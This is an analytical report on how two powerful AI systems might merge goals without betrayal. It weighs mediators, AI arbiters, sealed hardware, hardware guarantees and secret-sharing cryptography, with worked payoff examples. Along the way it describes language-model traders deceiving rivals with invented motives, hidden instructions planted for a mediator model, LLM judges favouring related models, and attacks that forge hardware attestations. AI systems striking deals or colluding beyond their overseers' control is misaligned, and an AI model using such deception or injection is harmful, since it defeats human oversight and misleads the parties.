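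Goldstein and Salib's solution is for the United States and China to put their money and best researchers into one laboratory that stays ahead of all others. It would build one base model, adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and split the computing power for running them about equally. Each country could then see the work for itself, much as A and B would watch a successor being built. The plan works only if neither country secretly runs a better laboratory, and Goldstein and Salib do not name an outsider to check for one.

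Scher and colleagues put much more weight on checking. Under their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, governments would ban AI training above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor training between 10²² and that limit. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would start with physical access to the chips. The researchers believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

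An escrow agent could use the same chip records and inspectors to check what A and B own. The limit of 16 chips would be too loose for this purpose. A group that small cannot train a leading model, but it can run many existing ones, so it could run a hidden copy of A. The agreement also aims to stop the development of superintelligence, so the governments that signed it would be more likely to forbid a merger between powerful AI systems than to guarantee one.

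## Could a neutral AI system be the guarantor?

A neutral AI system could respond within seconds of a breach and might understand a successor that no person can, which are the tasks human institutions find hardest. No one has built such a system, so the case for it rests on proposals, an almost 20-year-old theory of mediators, and recent experiments in which language models use very simple mediators.

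### Arbitrators, enforcers and bound agents

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020) proposes a highly capable arbitrator that would check promises but not punish anyone who broke them. Leskelä thinks that systems with unusual goals would accept this arbitrator more readily than a ruler, because they would not have to agree on any laws and would only have to expect to benefit from being able to make believable promises.

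Even the arbitrator may be unable to read the parties' networks, so she expects it to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as a system's origins, its past conduct and small inconsistencies in its behavior. A newly built successor has no past conduct, so the arbitrator would have to study how A and B had built it and what each had done beforehand.

Leskelä describes three ways such an arbitrator could come about, and each gives the parties something different to worry about.

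| Who sets it up | Why they would do it | What A and B might fear |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies or safety organizations | To help later AI systems cooperate | The builders gave it a bias of their own |
| The AI systems that will use it | To make their own promises believable | A rival hid a flaw in it during construction |
| One AI system that others already find credible | To gain security and resources | It has goals of its own and may sell its verdict |

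She also suggests that the arbitrator follow a few rules against aggression, so that nobody can use it for extortion. Without such rules, A could ask the arbitrator to certify that A will attack if B refuses to merge.

Using an existing system as the guarantor would take less work than building a new one. Suppose C understands A well because they share many components, and C also has a long history with B. A and B cannot judge each other, but C can vouch for each of them to the other. Longer chains of vouching are possible, but confidence falls quickly as links are added. In the worked example, A had to be at least 70% sure that B would complete the merger. If every link is 90% reliable and any failure means betrayal, A would be about 73% confident with three links but only 66% confident with four.

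C's pay is another difficulty. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula from game theory that divides the gains from cooperation and gives more to players who connect others. If C is paid a share of the merger's gains, it earns nothing when it reports that B is dishonest. A flat fee would be safer, for the reason given earlier for human mediators. Leskelä regards the whole network idea as a rough sketch.

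The jointly built, AI-run military that Forethought considers would go further than verification. The same essay describes a variant without an outsider, in which each side could hand its power to retaliate to an AI system. That system would retaliate even when doing so no longer served that side's interests, and could match its response to the size of the breach. Each side could instead install a system that would damage that side's own assets if that side broke the deal. In the worked example, a device that destroyed more than 35 of B's units after B betrayed A would remove B's temptation to do so. But A would have to know what B's device would do, and Forethought concedes that this may be hard to observe.

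*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, also puts the constraint inside each side's own systems. It proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions but refuse any that would violate a particular treaty. Governments would agree on the treaty's text and build their agents to follow it. The article compares this with how AI companies already train models to follow a written constitution. If the text was unclear, the agents could apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or the treaty could set up its own body to settle disputes.

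A treaty-following agent refuses to commit a breach, so nobody has to detect one and organize a response. Governments might also be able to monitor one another less intrusively. In a merger, the owners of A and B could use such agents to carry out the transfer. This would fail if B's owner kept a single ordinary agent in reserve and used it to cheat. It would also do little for two AI systems without owners, because B itself would have to be bound, and A would have to inspect B to know whether it really was. The idea is therefore most useful when governments control both systems, since no court above them could enforce the deal.

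### A mediator that only follows a rule

All these proposals require an outsider with a lot of intelligence, strength or honesty. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied an outsider that needs very little intelligence or strength. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), illustrates the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

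Now a mediator offers to play for anyone who asks, though each player can still play alone. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and that if only one does, it will defect for that player. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
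| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

If the other player delegates, a player gets 4 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Both players delegating is therefore a mediated equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. Delegating is also never worse than defecting, because either choice earns 6 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The players cannot both gain by abandoning the mediator together, since no cell gives both of them more than 4.

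The merger in the worked example has the same structure, with handing over resources as cooperation and keeping them and attacking as defection. If A delegates, it gets 55 units when B also delegates and 40 when B defects. Conflict would also have given A 40, so A does not need to trust B. The mediator must control what the parties delegate and be certain to follow its rule, but it does not need an army or skill at judging character.

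Tennenholtz also describes a mediator that never acts for anyone and only promises payments. Two users each choose a fast or a slow machine, and a machine runs at half speed if both choose it. A user alone on the fast machine gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. The mediator promises to pay user 1 10 if both choose the fast machine, and to pay user 2 the same if both choose the slow one. The fast machine is now always user 1's best choice and the slow one is always user 2's, so they choose different machines and the mediator pays nothing.

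This trick would not work for a merger. Tennenholtz states that a mediator can bring about an outcome for free only if that outcome is already an equilibrium, and completing the merger is not one. To make handing over as attractive as betrayal, the mediator would have to pay A and B 35 units each, a total of 70 units for a joint gain of 30. The mediator would spend far less by acting for the parties than by paying them to hand over.

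Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a symmetric game, in which the players are interchangeable, always has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff, according to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023). Merging systems will rarely be interchangeable, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that symmetry isn't essential. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, rational players can reach it through a mediator, even when they have to propose and vote on the mediator's rule themselves. They can also fail to reach it, because everyone defecting is still an equilibrium. In the table, a player who expects the other to defect gains nothing by delegating.

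The theory leaves out a problem that a merger would certainly have. As Ivanov and colleagues point out, a player in these games cannot pretend to delegate and then act on its own. In a merger, B could do that by delegating the resources A knows about and keeping a hidden copy of itself and some chips to run it on. Even if the mediator's rule is easy to write down, someone still has to find the assets and hold them.

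Ivanov and colleagues also had a mediator learn its strategy by trial and error alongside the players, in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and in games where players contribute to a shared fund. When they rewarded the mediator only for raising the total payoff, players sometimes refused to commit to it, either because its plan sacrificed their payoffs to raise the total or because they could do better by exploiting those who had committed. They fixed this by adding each player's incentives as a constraint on the mediator's training.

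Dai's paperclip and staple makers would each refuse a successor that maximized the sum of their utilities. An AI guarantor with its own idea of the common good may therefore get no customers. In some experiments, a mediator could achieve more when each commitment lasted longer. A merger is the extreme case, because a party that has shut down can never withdraw.

### Language models that design and use mediators

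In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a simulated market with 18 traders, each run by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each trader could produce one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. It lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit of the other goods it consumed, so a trader who made two units and swapped both earned 4 points in a round. When someone proposed a swap, the other trader could accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen instructed every trader to care only about its own total.

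The researchers ran this market for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. In one, the traders could only talk to each other. The other seven added a formal arrangement, such as reputation scores, fines or contracts. To test how well each arrangement held up, the researchers added programmed cheats in stages, until 16 of the 34 participants were cheats.

In the mediation condition, traders proposed designs for a mediator at the start and voted for one. The design specified what the mediator would do if both sides of a trade delegated to it, and if only one did. It could carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference or cancel. Traders then decided on each trade whether to delegate, and once both had done so, neither could cheat.

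The honest traders earned an average total of 1,556 points over the 200 rounds with mediation and 1,209 with communication alone. Mediation was also the only arrangement where their earnings rose in every stage as the number of cheats grew. The honest traders sent about 58% of trades through the mediator.

Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with language models and rewrote their instructions six times to make them more destructive. The most harmful version cited real trades but invented motives for them, such as a partner saving its best prices for someone else. Honest traders could check the trades but not the motives, and they traded less with each other. Their total fell by 13%, to 1,350.

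The crudest of the six attacks raised honest traders' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen think the attackers accidentally brought extra business to the market, but with only one run per condition, chance could also produce a difference of that size. If so, the 13% loss is uncertain, and so is mediation's 15% lead over its closest competitor, an arrangement that let traders cut ties with cheats. The 29% lead over communication alone is more convincing.

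Tewolde and colleagues ran a broader test in which six language models played four simple dilemmas against each other in every combination, three times each, with instructions to maximize their own points. To compare the games, they scaled the payoffs so that universal defection scored 0% and full cooperation scored 100%. Their results appear below next to those from the marketplace.

| Arrangement | Four dilemmas: share of the cooperative gain | Marketplace: honest traders' total |
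|---|---|---|
| None, or communication only | 7% | 1,209 |
| Mediation | 70% | 1,556 |
| Contracts | 80% | 1,130 |
| Reputation | 23–32% | 1,105 |
| Playing repeatedly with the same partner | 59% | Not a separate condition |

Contracts did best in the dilemmas, but in the marketplace they did worse than having no mechanism at all. The marketplace contracts took several steps to propose, sign and carry out, and traders broke 21% of those that came due. Mediation took a single step and did well in both settings. It also suits a merger better than reputation or repeated play, because two systems can merge with each other only once.

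Not every model used the mediator well. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, captured only 24% of the gain under mediation, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash captured over 85%. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that one option was best but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others, cooperation rose to 100% under mediation and fell to 2% without any arrangement.

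The models were fairly good at designing mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about trusting a partner with an investment, 80–89% of their designs made delegating to the mediator an equilibrium. The rate was about a fifth lower in the two harder games. In most of the games, at least one design won every participant's approval 70–90% of the time. A merger would need unanimous approval, because neither party would accept a rule it had voted against.

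These experiments are good evidence that self-interested language models will delegate to a mediator and can write a workable rule for it. They provide no evidence on whether an AI system can be trusted as the mediator, because in both studies ordinary software applied the winning rule exactly as written. That software had no goals and could not be bribed, and the attackers in the marketplace tried to deceive the traders, not the mediator.

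### Do AI judges favor their own kind?

A fixed rule is enough for plain facts, such as whether B's chips have arrived. But someone has to judge whether the successor contains a hidden bias toward B, or whether B's delay was an honest accident.

Forethought is optimistic about AI judges. For bets on hard philosophical questions, it suggests that the two sides choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the exact wording of the question, and require the model to pass fairness tests before it judges. Such a judge has no personal ties to either side, its biases may be easier to examine than a person's, and it may already have answered many similar questions fairly. The two sides would have to negotiate the choice of model and wording.

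Tests of existing models give some reason for doubt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had language models choose the better of two answers to a question. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, it reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and for an early version of Claude the difference was about 25%. The researchers had too little data to be sure that this was favoritism.

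*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined a possible cause of this favoritism. Models could often tell their own summaries from those written by other models or by people, and the better a model became at this through training, the more it preferred its own work. Removing the names from the evidence may therefore not hide which party produced it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also preferred models that had learned from the judge's own output or from that of a model in the same family.

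All of this work is about grading text, mostly by models that are now old, and a model that prefers its own answers is sometimes right to prefer them. The work doesn't show that the same model would overlook a broken promise by a related model. But even a small bias would matter. In the worked example, a ten-point drop in the share of breaches caught was enough to make B defect. A judge that was ten points more lenient toward B than toward A would protect B from A but leave A exposed to defection by B.

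A and B can test for this before they hand anything over. Each could plant the same kinds of flaws in practice designs, some written in its own style and some in its rival's, and they could compare how many the judge finds in each style. Choosing a judge from an unrelated developer is a sensible precaution, but few models are wholly unrelated because developers train on much of the same public text. If no judge passes, the parties could fall back on one verifier each, though they would then reject more good deals.

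### Why not build the successor directly?

Any guarantor that A and B build together is open to a serious objection. To trust it, they would have to agree on its design, watch its construction and satisfy themselves that neither had hidden anything inside. If they can do all that, they could build the successor the same way and would not need a guarantor.

In the worked example, suppose A is 90% sure that the successor is sound but only 60% sure that B won't cheat during the transfer. If either failure leaves A with 5 units, and the two risks are independent, A's confidence in the whole deal is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, which is below the 70% it needs. Now suppose a jointly built guarantor would remove the risk of B cheating if it worked, and A is 90% sure that it would. A's confidence rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and it goes ahead.

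The objection is therefore wrong to treat the guarantor as a substitute for the successor. A trusted the two machines equally but still needed both, because only the guarantor protected the transfer. In Dai's secure merger, however, the successor also protects the transfer. If only one party delivers, the successor acts exactly as that party would have acted. With such a successor, A's confidence would be the full 90%, and a separate guarantor would only add another machine that could fail.

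But this requires dormant copies of A and B, which make the successor harder to check. If the copies cut A's confidence in the successor to 65%, the direct merger would fail. The parties could leave the copies out if a separate mediator returned the deposits after a failed transfer. The usual reply to the objection is that a guarantor can be simpler, narrower and more temporary than a successor. This reply works for a mediator that applies a fixed rule, because the whole rule may fit on a page, while a successor has to pursue a compromise between two goals in unforeseen situations. Sealed hardware might also let both parties confirm that the mediator is running the rule they approved.

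The reply is weaker for Leskelä's arbitrator, which is narrow but not simple. It has to be far more capable than A and B, and if they could verify the honesty of such a system, they could probably verify the successor's. However, they can test an arbitrator by planting lies and seeing whether it catches them, and there is no comparable test of how a successor will behave a century after its rivals have gone. The arbitrator also never has to own anything, so the parties can stop paying for it if it stops being useful.

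The objection mostly succeeds against an enforcer. A machine that can defeat A and B together and follows terms they wrote jointly already has most of what makes a successor dangerous. Leskelä says that a world with a central power able to punish every system would not be genuinely multipolar, and one of her readers wondered whether even her arbitrator would amount to a single ruling agent. Making the enforcer temporary helps only if it agrees to stop. An escrow agent has a simpler job but poses a similar risk, because an hour is enough time for it to steal everything it holds.

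The objection also does not apply if A and B can use an outsider that already exists. By the time they want to merge, an AI arbiter might already have spent years settling disputes for thousands of others. Leskelä doubts that such a record would prove much, because a system planning one major betrayal would behave well until the stakes were high enough. A reader of her post replied that if everyone discounted small acts of honesty for this reason, dishonest systems would gain less from them, and a good record would become informative again. Even so, the record would be informative only if the arbiter could have gained from a betrayal in some of its past cases.

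## Could trusted hardware hold the deposits?

A mediator that applies a fixed rule needs little intelligence, but it has to run on a computer whose owner can normally read and change everything on it. Chip makers already sell a partial remedy called a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside it. Cloud companies rent these to customers who don't want the company to see their data. If A and B ran the escrow agent's program in one, the agent's staff should be unable to open the deposits.

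### How a chip vouches for a program

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how the chip maker AMD does this. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that it never reveals to the owner's software, and it detects that software's attempts to change the memory. Because A may be far away and cannot see whether a machine is really sealed, it also needs attestation, the chip's signed statement of which program it is running.

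The chip starts by measuring the program. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, or fingerprint, that changes if anything in the file changes. The chip loads the program one page of memory at a time and updates the fingerprint after each page:

Dₙ = H(Dₙ₋₁, H(page n), address of page n, permissions for page n)

Here H is the hash function and Dₙ is the fingerprint after n pages. Each fingerprint is an input to the next, so the final one changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads the pages in a different order.

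The chip then signs a report containing the final fingerprint. It derives the signing key from secrets that AMD fused into it during manufacture, and a chain of certificates connects that key to a master key that AMD guards. A checks the certificates and the signature, and compares the fingerprint with the one it calculated from its own copy of the program. A sends no secrets until these checks pass.

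The program can also add a short message to the report. A sends it a random number to include in the message, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The message also includes the fingerprint of an encryption key the program created inside the sealed area, and only the program can open what A encrypts with that key.

AI models run mostly on graphics processors, so the seal has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the main processor and the graphics processor each produce a signed report, and the link between them is encrypted. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, up to eight of its processors can work together this way at close to normal speed. Eight are enough for an escrow program and for many language models, but a powerful successor would probably need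 far more.

### A merger through a sealed program

No one has used this hardware for a merger, but a protocol might go like this:

1. A and B write an escrow program together, and each calculates the fingerprint it should have.
2. A host, preferably neither A nor B, starts the program, and both parties check the chip's report.
3. Each party encrypts its weights and its control keys, meaning the passwords and codes that operate its chips, accounts and machinery, and sends them to the program.
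4. The program uses the control keys to set new ones that neither party knows.
5. The program checks the agreed conditions: both deposits are complete, every control key works, the successor's file has the fingerprint that both parties approved, and the deadline has not passed.
6. If everything is in order, the program checks the attestation of the machines that will run the successor and sends them the control keys. Otherwise, it gives control back to A and B.

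Without the fourth step, A would keep its old passwords and give up nothing. The fifth step could be stricter if attestation covered more than a program's identity. *PAL*M* (2026) works toward this by attesting to properties of large AI models.

Sealed hardware could also limit the damage from a failed merger. In the earlier example, B learned A's secrets during the talks, which cut A's payoff from conflict from 40 units to 30. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies what happens when players can credibly promise to forget. It begins with a problem described by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it but has no reason to pay after seeing it. An AI agent in a sealed environment could inspect the information for the buyer, and the environment would erase what the agent had learned if no sale followed.

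B could send such an agent to examine A's secrets. If the merger failed and the hardware erased the agent's memory, A would still expect 40 from conflict, so it would no longer need a 40% chance of success before agreeing to talk. *Agenda*'s negotiation box, by contrast, depends on somebody destroying the box.

The escrow agent can't keep a readable copy of A's weights if the seal holds. But A can still keep one, because the protocol doesn't control the computers A used before.

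### A language model as go-between

One untested proposal puts a language model inside the sealed environment to help rivals find terms. Both sides first approve the program, including the model's instructions. Each then sends an encrypted statement of what it would really accept. The model looks for terms that satisfy both and reports either the minimum conditions for a deal or the absence of one. If no deal is possible, the program deletes everything, and neither side learns how close they came or which demand prevented a deal.

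Older cryptographic methods can compare two secret numbers, such as a buyer's highest price and a seller's lowest, but they need an exact formula. A language model can work with offers in ordinary language. For instance, it can detect that an exception one side wants conflicts with a definition the other side has used, and suggest a compromise.

A dishonest party could submit false limits several times and use the results to estimate its rival's limits. The program should therefore run only once for each negotiation. A party might also hide instructions to the model in its statement, or exploit a bias it knows of in the model. The proposal suggests running several different models and requiring them to agree.

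Attestation does not automatically cover the model, either. Asad and colleagues point out that the fingerprint in AMD's design covers only what the chip loads at the start, not files that the program opens later. The escrow program would itself have to check the fingerprint of the model's weights before running them.

This model would be a mediator, since it suggests terms and holds nothing. The same machine could also hold the deposits, but a short conventional program would be safer. A and B can read such a program line by line, while neither can be sure what a language model would do if it controlled everything they owned.

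### Guarantees built into AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan in which each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, monitor everything going in or out, sign claims about it and, if its owners wanted, enforce rules. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device, called a flexHEG for short, would wipe its secrets and could also permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG to act as the trusted third party because they think the major powers would find it extremely difficult to agree on a real one.

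The power to change the rules could belong to a chip's owner or to a group of states that must approve each change. Each device would have to install regular updates, perhaps every three months, or stop working. If A and B already used flexHEGs, they could deposit their chips without moving them, as with offline licensing, by giving the escrow agent the power to change the rules.

FlexHEGs could also solve the problem of hidden copies, at least for some systems. A device could block the export of a model's weights unless they are encrypted so that only certain other devices can open them. If A had run only on such devices since its training, they could send A's weights to the escrow agent and then delete their own copies. This would fail if A had ever run on an ordinary chip, so the parties would need to have adopted the devices long before they thought of merging.

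Petrie and colleagues also estimate that states would keep to an agreement that used flexHEGs if, roughly, breaking it gave a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race for AI, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth less than 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. If defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, these limits are close to the break-even point, because 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 is about 1. In the worked example, B gets 90 units from a successful betrayal, which is more than 1.5 times the 55 it gets from the merger. At the same odds, betrayal would be worth about 61 units to B on average, so B would break the deal.

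Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but they expect good physical security to take several years and early versions to be less secure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers cheaper approaches, such as adding parts to existing hardware or changing only its firmware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still calls flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules".

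Some of the physical protection is now appearing in commercial chips. AMD has announced a specialized line with a second layer of silicon that senses physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with it, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. The line is separate from the server processors that run sealed environments in data centers. AMD warns that the chips are tamper-resistant but not tamper-proof, and it expects to have samples in the second half of 2027.

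### The machine is in somebody's building

Today's sealed environments protect a program from the host's software, but the host still controls the physical machine and can cut its power at any time. AMD did not design its version to prevent this. Google noted the same exclusion when it reviewed TDX, a similar technology from Intel.

If the power failed after the fourth step of the protocol, when only the sealed program holds the new control keys, A and B would both be locked out of everything they had deposited. They could guard against this by giving each new key an expiry date, after which control returns to the original owner unless the successor has taken over. A power cut would then cancel the merger, but A and B would regain control of their deposits.

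The host could still let through the message that releases A's assets and block the one that releases B's. The successor would get A's resources while B kept its own. To prevent this, all the locks would have to respond to one shared message that nobody could block for only some of them.

The parties could also run the program on several machines in different buildings. More operators make it easier to catch a machine that gives a wrong answer, because one honest operator is enough to notice. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that each added operator could also leak the whole secret, unless the parties split it among the machines.

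Attestation also depends on the chip's maker. Anyone with the maker's master key could certify a fake chip, so the maker is a kind of guarantor that somebody has to watch. The keys inside individual chips can leak too. Asad and colleagues describe research in which researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys of an early generation of AMD's chips. With that secret, they could forge reports. AMD patched the flaw they had used.

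Even a genuine report only identifies a program. If both parties approved the escrow program without noticing that it contains a back door, the chip will correctly report a matching fingerprint. The report also may not show which machine the parties are talking to. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine while the customer checked the report of a genuine one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

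The most serious results of 2025 and 2026 concern physical attacks. In the fall of 2025, researchers published several attacks that broke into the sealed environments on Intel and AMD processors. One of them, TEE.fail, worked on the newest generation from both companies and let the researchers forge reports that passed Intel's checks. SecurityWeek reported that it also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on the Intel or AMD processor beside them. In 2026 another group disclosed DDRop, which, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, gave them full control of sealed programs on Intel's TDX and let them forge attestations. The effect on AMD's version was more limited. No simple software patch can fix the weakness.

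Both manufacturers acknowledged the findings but said that their products were never meant to resist someone with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research did not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix. However, AMD's processors now check for one class of attack at startup and include the result in the attestation report, and some recent Intel processors offer a mode that adds protection against a similar class.

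Ordinary customers may find this risk acceptable, because a large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. But in a merger, the host might be working for B, which could gain everything A owns. If B could forge a report, A would encrypt its deposit and unknowingly send it straight to B.

Intel advises customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. It is also introducing a way for data center operators to sign a statement that they control a particular processor. *Mind the Gap* describes a similar protocol that combines the chip maker's signature with the operator's. A would then know whose building its deposit was in, though it would still have to trust the people there. Their job would be easier than an ordinary escrow agent's, since they would guard a machine without needing to see the secrets inside, and human institutions are already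 fairly good at guarding buildings.

The hardware also has a limited life. Intel plans to phase out SGX, an older kind of sealed environment, and to support existing machines only into the early 2030s, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware). An agent that held back part of the deposits for decades would have to move them to new chips several times, and the parties would have to check each move.

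### Rivals who trust no common chip

If A's owners are American and B's are Chinese, they may not agree on any chip manufacturer. Inspecting the chips may not reassure them, because researchers have shown that a factory can make changes that an ordinary optical inspection would miss. The American and Russian governments discussed arms control for decades without agreeing on a chip that both could trust.

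Naci Cankaya's draft design for checking data centers, nicknamed the Glass Perimeter, assumes that each side trusts only its own chips and will not risk the theft of its models, but that both will accept physical inspection. If B wants to check what A's data center is doing, B installs its own computer on the site. All data enters and leaves the building as light in optical fibers, and a glass splitter with no electronics sends a copy of the outgoing light to B's computer.

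B's computer reads everything that leaves the building, but it may send home only a serial number, a fingerprint of each output and a signature. A passes these messages on after calculating the fingerprints itself to make sure they contain no secrets. B then picks outputs to audit. For each one, A delivers the original input and the model's weights to a secure room, where a computer from each side repeats the calculation and compares fingerprints. B's computer has unrestricted access to this material, but only its signed verdict leaves the room.

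B does not need to audit much. If a fraction f of the outputs break the rules, the chance that n random audits all miss them is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. After 300 clean audits, B can be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the outputs break the rules, and after 10,000, fewer than 0.03%.

These odds work well for an agreement about a data center's daily operations but are less reassuring in a merger, where a single message could carry a stolen control key to a hidden copy of A. Out of a million messages, 0.03% is 300. The design also needs calculations that give exactly the same result every time, and it is harder to apply to training than to finished models. Under the proposal, a dispute between the two computers goes to a neutral third computer or to human inspectors, so an outsider may still be necessary.

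The secure room may be the most useful part for a merger. Each party could use its own chips there to examine the successor and send out only a yes or a no. This would give each party its own verifier. It would not provide an escrow agent unless every release required a key from each side, because the deposits would still be on one side's chips or the other's.

Arms inspectors have worked on similar problems for longer. For about two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. Confirming that an object is a real nuclear warhead is harder, because the radiation measurements that would prove it would also reveal its design.

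Engineers have therefore designed detectors that keep the measurement inside a closed box, compare it with an agreed standard and show only a green or red light. The warhead's owner worries that the box might record secrets, and the inspector worries that it might always show green. Britain and Norway jointly designed such a box in response. At Princeton University, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built one around a 1970s processor, because the chip's designers were very unlikely to have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection and its circuits are large enough to examine. Governments have tested such equipment in exercises, but no treaty has yet relied on it to verify the dismantling of real warheads.

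Inspectors can also protect themselves by choosing equipment at random. Suppose B supplies ten identical machines for the escrow program, and A randomly picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If A's inspection always finds a doctored machine, B does best by doctoring only one, which gives it a 10% chance of success. In the worked example, B gets 90 units if this works and 40 from conflict if A finds the doctored machine and calls off the merger. That averages 45, less than the 55 from an honest merger, so B has no reason to try even without a guarantor to punish it. Even if A's inspection had only a 50% chance of spotting each doctored machine, doctoring more of them would not improve B's chance of success, which would still be 10% with two doctored machines and would fall to 7.5% with three and about 0.2% with all ten.

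Choosing machines at random works because A can compare them with an approved design. Warhead inspectors also need a standard for comparison, such as a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. A and B could check that the successor's file matches the version they approved, but they could not check that version's honesty by comparison, because they would have no successor already known to be honest.

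## Could cryptography or contract code replace the trusted party?

With a sealed processor, A and B don't have to trust the escrow agent's staff, but they still have to trust a chip maker and whoever guards the building. For some jobs, cryptography can reduce the need for trust further by dividing a secret or a calculation so that nobody holds enough of it to cheat. Contract code, a program that holds money and pays it out by a fixed rule, can do some of the escrow agent's work. Both already exist, but they act on keys, numbers and digital money, and a merger also involves chips, buildings and goals.

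### A key in two halves

Suppose the key to the deposits is a number from 0 to 99, and the number is 37. To split it, someone picks a random number in the same range, say 82, and gives it to A. B gets 55, because 82 + 55 = 137, and dropping the hundred leaves 37.

Neither half alone reveals anything about the key. Whichever half A holds, each possible key corresponds to exactly one half that B could hold, and all of these are equally likely. Giving A the first digit and B the second would be much less secure, since each would then have only ten keys left to try. Real keys are far longer, but they are also split so that neither half reveals anything.

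Whoever made the split still knows the key. A and B can avoid this by each choosing one half in secret. If they choose 82 and 55, the key is 37, although nobody has ever seen it. Cryptographers also have methods for using such a key, for instance to sign a payment, without putting the halves together.

With only two halves, either party can block the release forever, and B could refuse to use its half until A agreed to better terms. If they swap halves instead, whoever is due to send second can keep both. No exchange of messages can prevent this, as Even and Yacobi proved.

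A threshold scheme, in which any k of n holders can act together but fewer than k cannot, makes blocking harder. For example, the key could be 37, the starting point of a straight line that rises by a random amount, say 20, at each step. The next three points, 57, 77 and 97, go to A, B and an outsider, C, respectively. Any two of them can work out the line and so the key. One point alone is consistent with every possible key, provided the numbers wrap around at a suitable prime, such as 101.

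C cannot steal the deposits alone, and if B stalls, A and C can finish without B. But B and C can together steal from A, so although the scheme limits what C can do, it still depends on C being honest.

### Calculating with hidden numbers

Splitting numbers also lets parties calculate without showing each other their figures. Suppose A, B and C own 20, 30 and 40 units of computing power and want to know only the total. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, again dropping any hundreds from the sum, then keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

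| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 20 | 47 | 91 | 82 |
| B splits 30 | 15 | 68 | 47 |
| C splits 40 | 73 | 9 | 58 |
| Each announces its sum | 35 | 68 | 87 |

The three announced sums add up to 190, which leaves 90, the correct total. Nobody has seen anyone else's number.

This is a simple case of secure multi-party computation. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, describe the general setting: parties that distrust each other communicate to evaluate a function of their inputs. Each party should learn only its own answer and what that answer reveals about the other inputs.

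If only two parties, A and B, calculated a total, each could subtract its own number to find the other's. A yes-or-no answer would reveal less. If A will accept no less than 55% of the successor's goals and B no less than 40%, the calculation could show that a deal is possible without revealing either limit. It would not check whether A and B had entered their true limits, so A could still bluff.

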